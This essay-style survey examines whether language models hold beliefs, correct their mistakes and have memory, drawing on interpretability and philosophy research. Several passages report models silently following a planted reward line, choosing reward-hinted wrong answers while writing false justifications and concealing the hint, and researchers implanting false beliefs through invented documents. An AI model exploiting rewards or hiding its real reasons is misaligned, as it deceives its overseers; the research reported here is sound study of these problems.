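A feature for Texas can be active whenever Texas is relevant, regardless of which claims about Texas the model represents as true. To find something more like a belief, researchers have looked for differences between the activations for true and false sentences. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true sentences from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model.

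Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested such probes on sentences containing "not". Accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to about the level of guessing. A probe trained only on sentences like "Paris is in France" might have learned to detect that Paris and France go together, as they also do in the false sentence "Paris is not in France".

Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for detecting truth that doesn't need labelled examples. It looks for a direction that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as the probabilities of truth should. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes could satisfy this condition and still be poor at detecting truth. The condition is too weak because other properties also switch when we negate a sentence. For example, if most people on the internet would agree with a sentence, most of them would disagree with its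 negation.

In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the failure on negated sentences. In several models, they found one direction that separates true from false sentences in general and another that reverses for negated sentences. Suppose a true sentence scores +1 on the general direction and a false one −1. On the other direction, ordinary sentences get the same scores, but negated ones get the opposite. A probe that adds the two scores gives true ordinary sentences +2 and false ones −2, but it gives every negated sentence 0, so it can't separate true negated sentences from false ones. By separating the two directions, Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy. The early failures were therefore at least partly failures of the probes, and don't show that the models lack a general distinction between true and false.

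Even a perfect truth probe might detect only what the model has learned about how people describe the world. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest four standards for belief-like states: they should be accurate reasonably often, cohere with one another, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark provided some evidence on the last standard by changing a model's activations along a truth direction, which made it treat false statements as true.

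Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change something like a belief Opus 4.6 held about its situation. They asked it for a random odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited descriptions of its activations to say that even numbers were penalised, and added the corresponding change to the activations at one token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so it seems to have changed a state that affects behaviour through what the model is trying to do, as Fodor's account requires.

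But Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number when there was no line about rewards. The edit might have simply erased the information about the reward, in which case the model would have done what the user asked. To show that the model now had the opposite belief, the researchers would need a case in which "penalised" and "not rewarded" lead to different answers.

### How much researchers can explain

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Translating activations into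 text is proving more practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

Other researchers have become more optimistic about complete explanations. Many had thought that networks store unrelated features in the same neurons, the units of a layer, because there are more features than neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for this, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will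 be active.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions if we look at what activates it, but only one if we look at what it adds. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons stood for something related to the fact.

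If these results hold up, they will make it easier to say what individual parts of a model represent. Explaining a whole answer would still require an account of how thousands of parts combine. The lack of such an account isn't evidence that the parts represent nothing, any more than it is for brains.

### Does understanding require a coherent world model?

People on both sides often ask whether networks have world models, which are internal representations of some part of the world that a system can use to work out what would happen in different circumstances. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that networks can predict very well without a coherent world model. The interventions on Othello-GPT and Claude suggest that networks still represent and use many particular facts.

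A state can meet the information and use conditions even if the rest of the model's picture of the world is incoherent. The features for Texas help the model get from "Dallas" to "Austin", whether or not its map of Texas is coherent. People's maps aren't fully coherent either. In the 1970s the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tend to place Reno east of San Diego, because Nevada is mostly east of California. Reno is actually further west, but the mistake doesn't show that people fail to understand what Nevada is.

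Understanding some things requires a more coherent representation than understanding others. A taxi driver who knows Manhattan can usually find another route when a street is closed. A model whose accuracy falls to 67% after a few closures lacks much of that ability, though it may still represent individual streets correctly.

A complete and coherent world model might not be enough either. Douglas Hofstadter imagined a huge network of dominoes arranged so that a certain one falls only if 641 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Someone who kept track of every domino could predict that this one would stay standing without realising that it does so because 641 is prime.

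## Whether a language model can be in error and correct itself

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Texas became active when a question mentioned Dallas. Suppose they also became active for Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma. We would want to say that the model had put Tulsa in the wrong state. But if the features stand for whatever activates them, they stand for "Texas or Tulsa" and the model has made no mistake. Features that could never be wrong about where a city is wouldn't represent it as being in one place rather than another.

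### Flies, bees and frog food

Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with frogs. Suppose a state in a frog's brain occurs when a fly passes and occasionally when a bee does. Millière and Buckner point out that if the state represents whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is correct both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. On the simple causal theory, she believes that the animal is a cat or a small fox, so her belief is true.

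The most common solution appeals to functions. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive and reproduce. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but fails to perform it. Similarly, a brain state can have the function of carrying information about something because evolution or learning selected it for doing so. The state is wrong when it occurs without the thing it was selected to track.

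It can be hard to say what an internal state represents. Ruth Millikan argues that the state that makes a frog snap at a fly helped the frog's ancestors only when food was present, so it means "frog food here" rather than "fly here". On her account, the frog is mistaken when it snaps at a lead pellet but not when it snaps at an edible beetle.

Fred Dretske raised the harder case of some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, which takes them down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. We could say that their magnets misrepresented where the safe sediment was, or that they correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Natural selection fits either description, because in the past following the local field led the bacteria to safe sediment.

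### Plus and "quus"

Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about people in 1982. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic says that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person always meant a different function, "quus":

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All of the person's past sums fit both functions, so what makes it true that they meant plus?

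There are three objections to the theory that people mean plus because they are disposed to give answers such as "125". First, nobody is disposed to give any answer to a sum with more digits than they could read in a lifetime. Second, some people regularly forget to carry, and the theory implies that they are correctly computing some other function. Third, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that many philosophers take Kripke to require a fact about how people *ought* to answer, and a disposition is only a fact about how they will.

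Kripke also considered the reply that the person is like a machine that embodies addition. Real machines have finitely many parts, and they break down. To say that a machine has broken down, rather than that it is computing some other function perfectly, we have to know what its designer meant it to do.

In the solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein, no fact about one person settles whether she means addition by "plus". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can say that she does if her answers agree with ours in enough cases. On this view, the standard comes from a community.

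The network that adds hours on a 113-hour clock is a real example of something like quus. Its answers match ordinary addition whenever the total is below 113, but for 55 + 71 it gives 13. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the network should be adding ordinary numbers or hours. The researchers scored its answers by the clock during training, which makes 13 correct.

This doesn't fully answer Kripke, since any finite set of training examples also fits countless strange rules that give different answers on other inputs. But it gives a standard for judging the network that doesn't depend on what the network outputs.

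### What training selects for

Suppose a pretraining text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." A network that predicts "Sydney" has done what this training rewards, although the sentence is false. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that prediction therefore gives a network's states functions that concern language and not the world. A chatbot built to diagnose patients is different, in his view, because it fails if the patient has a different disease from the one it names.

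Dretske's bacteria raise the same difficulty. They reach safe sediment only by following a magnetic field, and a language model learns about Australia only through text. As long as the text is accurate, training favours tracking both the text and the facts about Australia.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can separate factual error from failure to predict what people write. If developers reward a model for factual accuracy, answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital counts as a failure, however often people write it. Internal states that help the model answer "Canberra" persist because they carry information about Australia, so they acquire the function of carrying it. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that pretraining can sometimes give internal states such functions too. Othello-GPT predicts legal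 moves well only if it keeps track of the board, so training it to predict moves may have selected for states that track the squares.

They report Jumbly Grindrod's objection that, since base models are already impressive, it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having meaning and lacking it. They answer that being impressive is separate from having meaning, because simple animals have states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive output without having such states.

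A more serious worry is that human raters reward what they believe is accurate, and they can be wrong. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Training on such ratings selects partly for approval, which only sometimes coincides with truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore stronger for answers that someone has checked against the facts.

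Their theory also has a strange consequence. If a model's weights came about by pure chance but were identical to those of a trained model, the two would give the same answers to every question, yet only the trained model's states would have content. The other model would have no history that makes some of its outputs failures. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and add that even brief further training would begin to supply the missing history. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability will see this consequence as a reason to reject the theory.

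*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the functions of a system's parts depend on what people design, deploy or use the system to do, rather than on its history. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, any internal part that helps by carrying information about Australia has the function of carrying that information, even if nobody knows the part exists. Similarly, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because of minerals that form tiny plates. On this account, the plates had the function of making the concrete last, although no Roman could have known about them.

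This fits how engineers talk about failures, since they care about a model's current purpose. It also implies that the same activation could be wrong in a geography lesson and correct in a novel where Sydney is Australia's capital. But if people's purposes set the standard, the model's states seem to have only derived intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of original intentionality can't rest on functions that depend on someone's intentions.

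Whichever theory we choose, we could still misjudge what a model's state is about. In a later summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of these states may be partly "alien", because the model's training rewarded distinctions that people don't draw. An apparent misuse of a human concept could then be a correct use of a concept we lack.

### Finding a mistake inside the network

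Once we have a theory of what a state should track, we can test whether the state caused a particular mistake. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could do this for grammar. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If the model has misrepresented the subject as plural, a probe trained on other sentences should output "plural" for this one. The researchers would then shift the activation until the probe outputs "singular", changing as little other information as possible, and check whether the model now writes "is".

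If shifting the activation towards "singular" makes the model write "is", we have some evidence that it made the mistake because it represented the subject as plural. If the probe had output "singular" from the start, the model would have had the right information and failed to use it. The test can't establish that the activation *should* have been singular, because that depends on the theory of functions. As with other interventions, the shift might also favour "is" by some unrelated route.

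### When a network compensates for damage

Some networks keep giving the right answer after researchers disable the part that normally produces it. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, units that carry out attention within a layer, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had done little began to copy the name.

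In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model and called it the Hydra effect. They were surprised because the model had not been trained with random parts switched off, a method that encourages networks to develop backups.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that compensation occurs in several families of models, but that it is incomplete and varies a lot between inputs. Some of the compensation is a side effect of a step that rescales each activation vector. Disabling a head can make the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. The rescaling alone could make up for as much as 30% of a head's direct effect on the output.

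Calling this self-correction is misleading, because nothing in the rescaling compares the answer with a correct one. The researchers supply that standard, because they know that Mary should get the drink. If the disabled head had been promoting "John", the same step could have helped restore the mistake. The small pattern-restoring network likewise settled on −p as readily as on p.

### When a model checks its own text

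A model that reviews what it has written is closer to doing what people mean by correcting oneself. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after a second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%.

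Some earlier studies had reported improvements from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues noticed that those studies had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score in maths rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. This method lets a model change only its wrong answers, so its score can hardly fall.

The main difficulty seemed to be finding mistakes. Gladys Tyen and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 found the first error in step-by-step reasoning only about half the time. Models were much better at correcting an error if someone told them where it was.

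Training can improve a model's ability to correct itself. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind rewarded a Gemini model for getting competition maths problems right on a second attempt, with a bonus for improving on the first. Before this training, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. Afterwards, it rose from 60% to 64.4%.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a larger change with a simpler reward. It trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems with known answers and rewarded only correct final answers in the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. During training, its written reasoning grew much longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other methods, although nobody had given it examples of doing so. By 2026, according to Millière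 and Buckner, the most advanced language models all went through a stage of post-training that taught them to reason in text before answering.

We can't credit the whole improvement to self-correction. Zichen Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that base models already wrote phrases like "let me check again" before such training, and that this checking often didn't lead to a correct answer. R1-Zero may have become better at solving problems the first time as well as at noticing mistakes.

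Models also often fail to correct their own errors. Ken Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models identical errors either in a user's message or in what appeared to be their own unfinished answer. On average, 14 models without special training for reasoning failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models could correct these errors but often didn't. Models trained to reason had a much smaller gap.

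Written proofs are harder to check than final answers, because a proof can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reported that a model asked to write and grade a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when a separate grader easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored, and rewarded the proof-writing model for assessing its own work accurately. With many rounds of writing, grading and revising, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university maths competition where the typical human score is close to zero.

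The model applies a standard here, in the sense that its assessment affects what it writes next. Human experts supplied that standard through the scores used to train the grader.

### When something outside gives the verdict

A model can also submit its work to a program that doesn't miss the same errors it does. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, and otherwise returns an error message. Yong Lin, Shange Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Goedel-Prover-V2 to revise its proofs in response to these messages. With 32 tries at each problem in a standard collection, it proved 88.1% of the problems without the messages and 90.4% with them. The improvement is small partly because few problems were left to solve.

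Lean checks proofs independently of the model, but people still have to decide what to prove. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, the model can give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Software tests are less reliable, because a program can pass every test and still fail on untested inputs.

A model also has to judge when to trust an outside result. If Claude Opus 4.6 had accepted the rigged code tool's output, it would have replaced its correct answer of 491 with 492.

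### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A model's written reasoning may not describe what happened in the network. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and separately working out the last digit. When researchers asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1. So if a model writes "Wait, that's wrong" and then changes its answer, it may have changed the answer for some reason other than having found the error.

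In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that reason before answering. They added hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

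In another experiment, researchers trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The model learned to choose the rewarded answer more than 99% of the time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. It often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether a model's written steps are valid can be surprisingly unrelated to whether its final answer is correct. Some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. One possible explanation is that extra tokens let a network do more computation, whatever the tokens mean to a reader.

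But the written reasoning often does affect the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. On some tasks the final answer usually changed, while on others it hardly ever did. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that when a task is too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results, those results have to appear in the text in some form. We therefore have more reason to trust the written steps of a long calculation than a few sentences justifying an answer the model could have given at once.

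### Can a standard from training be the model's own?

People decide what counts as correct when they train a model, but this does not show that the model never corrects itself. Wittgenstein's pupil also learned from a teacher what counts as adding 2, and nobody concludes that the rule can never become the pupil's own. If being taught a standard prevented it from becoming the learner's own, most human standards could not become our own either.

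According to the theory that functions come from selection, a model's states can be wrong by their own standard, just as the frog's can. The frog doesn't have to know or accept that standard. Some philosophers require much more of a reasoner. Paul Boghossian, as Millière and Buckner describe his view, holds that someone who draws a conclusion must *take* the premises to support it. Other philosophers reject this condition because it would exclude unconscious reasoning and the reasoning of many animals.

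A less demanding test is whether a model keeps to a standard when a reward or an authority favours breaking it. A pupil who has learned to add 2 can object when the teacher writes 1004 after 1000, while a pupil who only wants approval will copy it down. Opus 4.6 kept to a standard when it reported 491 even though the tool gave a different answer, but it didn't mention the conflict. Chen and colleagues' model chose wrong answers because they earned a reward. Models therefore seem to keep to some standards in some circumstances, and how firmly they do so depends on what their training rewarded.

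A pupil may remember a teacher's correction the next day, but a conversation normally doesn't change a deployed model's weights. Unless something saves the correction, the model may make the same mistake for the next person who asks.

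## Whether a language model has memory or only a store of text

A language model can say who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and it can use a name that someone typed an hour ago in the same conversation. But when it repeats yesterday's mistake, it seems to have no memory of yesterday. If we define memory by what it does, a system has memory when it keeps information, finds it when it is relevant, and uses it in new ways. A diary only keeps information, while a simple search engine also finds it but returns the text as somebody wrote it. Someone who remembers that a friend is allergic to nuts can change a cake recipe for her, even if she never mentioned cake. This definition leaves aside what remembering feels like.

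### A machine that only looks things up

Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up every reply in a table, stores and retrieves information but never does anything new with it. In Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), programmers list every hour-long typed conversation in which one party always answers sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it searches for conversations that begin with everything typed so far and replies in the same way.

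Block says that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The machine never combines two things it has stored, so it could suggest a cake without nuts to someone who had mentioned an allergy only if the programmers had written out that whole conversation.

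Block thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" in how it processes information. This richness might involve general principles of learning and problem solving, but he admits he has no full account of it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. If Block is right, good conversation can't show that a language model understands, and we have to look at how it stores and uses information.

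### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small transformers by training them on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a transformer can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers used the transformer's predictions to compress the strings and counted the bits saved. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, a random token takes 11 bits to record. If the transformer gives the right token a probability of one half, recording it takes only 1 bit, so the transformer has memorised the other 10.

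The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, however many strings the researchers used. Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. Estimates vary with the data and the training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier figure of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits in its own experiments.

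Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. That is too little to hold a copy of its training text, let alone a table of all possible conversations.

Models memorise some passages word for word, and some of their high test scores may come from questions they saw in training. But a model can also reproduce a passage without having memorised it. If it correctly gives the value of 2¹⁰⁰, for example, it may have calculated it. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from real text and trained models on enough of it, the models completed passages from their training text about as often as passages they had never seen.

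So a language model isn't Blockhead, but it could still fill its limited capacity with crude rules of thumb.

### Memorising first and generalising later

Small networks sometimes memorise all their training examples but fail on new ones, then begin to get the new ones right after much more training. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 and called it grokking, a word for deep understanding from a novel by Robert Heinlein.

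The network that adds hours on a 113-hour clock learned in this way. A complete table for that clock has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries, whereas the method based on angles needs only a few frequencies. Beckmann and Queloz report that a network usually becomes simpler when it groks. One measure of this is minimum description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of the network. Training often includes a penalty for large weights, so a simpler method can eventually replace memorisation even though both give the right answers on the training examples. The change is more gradual than the rise in test scores. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the angle method had been developing for some time before the scores rose, while the network still relied on what it had memorised.

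Grokking impresses people who think understanding means seeing how facts are connected, because the network starts out like LOOK-UP and ends up like EQUATION. Beckmann and Queloz argue that someone who thinks networks only match surface statistics will struggle to explain it. But a pocket calculator also has a compact method for adding, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Unlike the calculator, the network found its method itself, which is a reason to credit it with learning. Whether it also understands addition depends on what else it can do with the method, and this network can't switch to a 12-hour clock.

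### Finding and changing facts in the weights

The weights also contain particular facts, which no general method could replace. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that the second part of each layer works like a memory with keys and values. When a vector matches a pattern (the key), the layer adds the corresponding information (the value) to it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such facts in GPT-2 XL, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", then restored the model's original activations one at a time to see which helped recover the answer. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered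 up to 8.7 of these points.

They then edited one layer so that the model put the Space Needle in Paris. Suppose W is a matrix in that layer, k is the key for the Space Needle, and v is the value that makes the model answer "Paris". If k has length one, a simplified version of the edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ

The new matrix turns k into v. If the key for the Colosseum is at right angles to k, the Colosseum's value stays the same. (The small pattern-repairing network stored its pattern in a similar way.) Real keys overlap, so the full formula includes a correction that disturbs other facts as little as possible.

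The edited model also gave the new answer to reworded questions, but the edits worked in only one direction. Editing a model to say that the Space Needle is in another city doesn't change its answer when asked for a landmark in Seattle. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also found that knowing which layer seems to store a fact doesn't help researchers choose the best layer to edit. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the researchers found where the model had stored the fact.

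If a model remembers a fact in the full sense, changing it should change whatever follows from it. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also say that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that edited models often fail to make these further changes. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for a later editing method, AlphaEdit, on 100 edits of this kind. The new facts always carried over to another name for the same person, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince. But accuracy was only 21% on logical consequences, and zero on questions that identify the person indirectly, such as who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are.

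Some edits seem to do little more than link a name to a word. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give the example of an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. After one set of such edits to Llama 3 8B, using a method called MEMIT, the model gave the new answer 98.2% of the time. When the researchers added "not" to the end of the prompt ("The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not"), it still gave that answer 69.4% of the time. The results are more mixed than Liu and colleagues' claim that all the methods collapse on all four of their datasets. On one dataset, the model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 77.5% of the time without "not" and 6.2% of the time with it.

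These failures may reflect the editing methods more than how models store what they learn in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared such edits with training on tens of thousands of invented documents that treat a false claim as true. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B used the higher temperature in code for a smart oven and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually defended such claims when another model argued against them. Its use of the temperature in the oven code meets the third condition for memory, since the documents were not about programming ovens.

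The method worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

Researchers can also state a new fact in the prompt. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, this worked better than editing the weights, but Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandon such facts when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that training a model to accept facts in its prompt helped, but the model still gave in to repeated objections. Giving in isn't necessarily a defect of memory, because a model that has learned from thousands of documents that cakes bake at 350°F has good reason to doubt one sentence that contradicts them.

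### Keeping track of the current text

Within the current text, attention scores each earlier token by comparing its key with a vector for the current token, called a query. The model can therefore retrieve information from thousands of tokens back in a single step.

That isn't enough if the text mentions several similar things. Suppose a prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say where Bob lives, the model has to know which country goes with which person, and it can't have learned this in training because the people are invented. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models solve this problem with something like matching labels. In a simplified form:

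activation for "France" = vector for France + label for the first pair

"Alice" and "France" get labels for the first pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get labels for the second. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a model with about 30 billion weights by swapping the labels on the two countries. The model then put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less. When they swapped the labels on the names as well, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random vectors instead of swapping the labels had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the labels to keep track of who lives where.

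Longer lists are harder for models. The main tests in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* used only two people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". Models partly rely on a group's position in the list, which works well near the beginning and the end but poorly in the middle. They make up for this by also using the word in the question to find its partner, and a direct pointer to the answer. The researchers found this mixture in all nine models they tested.

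Models can also learn to follow a chain of such connections. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs. A program might include the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q" among irrelevant ones, and end with a query for the value of z. To answer, the network has to trace z to q, q to b, and b to 8. It can't have memorised every possible program, because it trained on 450,000 and there are more than 10³⁶ even if we count only those that give 16 different letters a digit each.

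At first the network learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned a shortcut, giving the number in the first or second line, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Later it learned to follow the chains and got more than 99.9% of new programs right. When the researchers changed the activations that carried the 8 along the chain, the answer changed too. But the network still used the shortcut when the answer was in the first line, and overrode it only when necessary.

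### Weights that stay fixed

The model loses all of this information about the current text when the conversation ends. Someone can teach a model the rules of an invented card game and play a few rounds, but the next user will have to explain the game again. Critics argue that a system that never learns from its own experience doesn't really understand what it talks about.

Block considers a similar objection to the lookup machine, that it couldn't discuss the latest news. He replies that a person who knows nothing about recent events, like Robinson Crusoe on his island, can still be intelligent. But Crusoe learned a great deal about the island, while a model with fixed weights would have to learn about it again in every conversation.

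Developers can give a model an external memory, such as the notes that language agents save and reread. The model alone hasn't learned anything, but the model and its notes together can keep information, find it and use it in new ways. How well this works depends on what the software saves and whether it finds the right note later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback while their weights stay fixed.

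Changing the weights after every conversation carries other risks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. As it learned the new sums, it quickly stopped getting the old ones right. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have been trying to prevent it since. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small language model learns from its users' feedback and when it gets worse.

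There is also a practical reason to keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that safety reviews, test results and official approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and may no longer apply if the model changes. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, but leaves one of the eight steps in its argument open.

No method of continual learning is best so far. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several on a series of changing tasks. Methods that only rewrite the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later stages. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights according to rewards, handled changes in the facts best, but unreliable rewards easily made it learn the wrong things.

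### People who cannot form new memories

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of his brain, including most of the hippocampus on both sides. Afterwards, Molaison could understand people and converse with them, but he soon forgot that they had spoken. The psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes by working out relations among its digits. A minute or so later, he had forgotten both the number and being asked to remember it.

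Nobody concluded that Molaison didn't understand his conversations, so understanding something doesn't require the ability to remember it later. He did need other kinds of memory, which he still had. He knew what words meant because he had learned them before the operation, and he could keep the last few sentences in mind. A language model's weights and activations have somewhat similar functions.

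The comparison is imperfect because Molaison had learned his words by living among people and things, and he could still acquire some skills. Over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each time he believed he had never tried it before. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve even in this way.

Amnesia also limits what a person can come to understand. Molaison could understand a remark, but he couldn't follow a friendship as it developed over years, because he forgot each new acquaintance between meetings. A model without saved notes has the same difficulty with a project that takes months, however well it understands each question about it.

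## What failures on simple tasks show

Some doubt about whether models understand what people ask them comes from their failures on questions that seem easy. In February 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away when your car needs washing. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. In a later test of 53 models, only five consistently gave the right answer.

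### The argument from brittleness

Grzankowski and colleagues compare such failures to those of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everybody else's. The tutor would begin to suspect that the student had cheated or memorised the answers. The corresponding argument about models has three steps:

1. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
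2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of the model's successes.

How much these failures should lower our confidence that models understand meaning depends on what else could explain their successes. Millière and Buckner describe the usual alternative explanation, that models interpolate. On this account, models can handle questions that are similar enough to their training examples but often fail on the rest.

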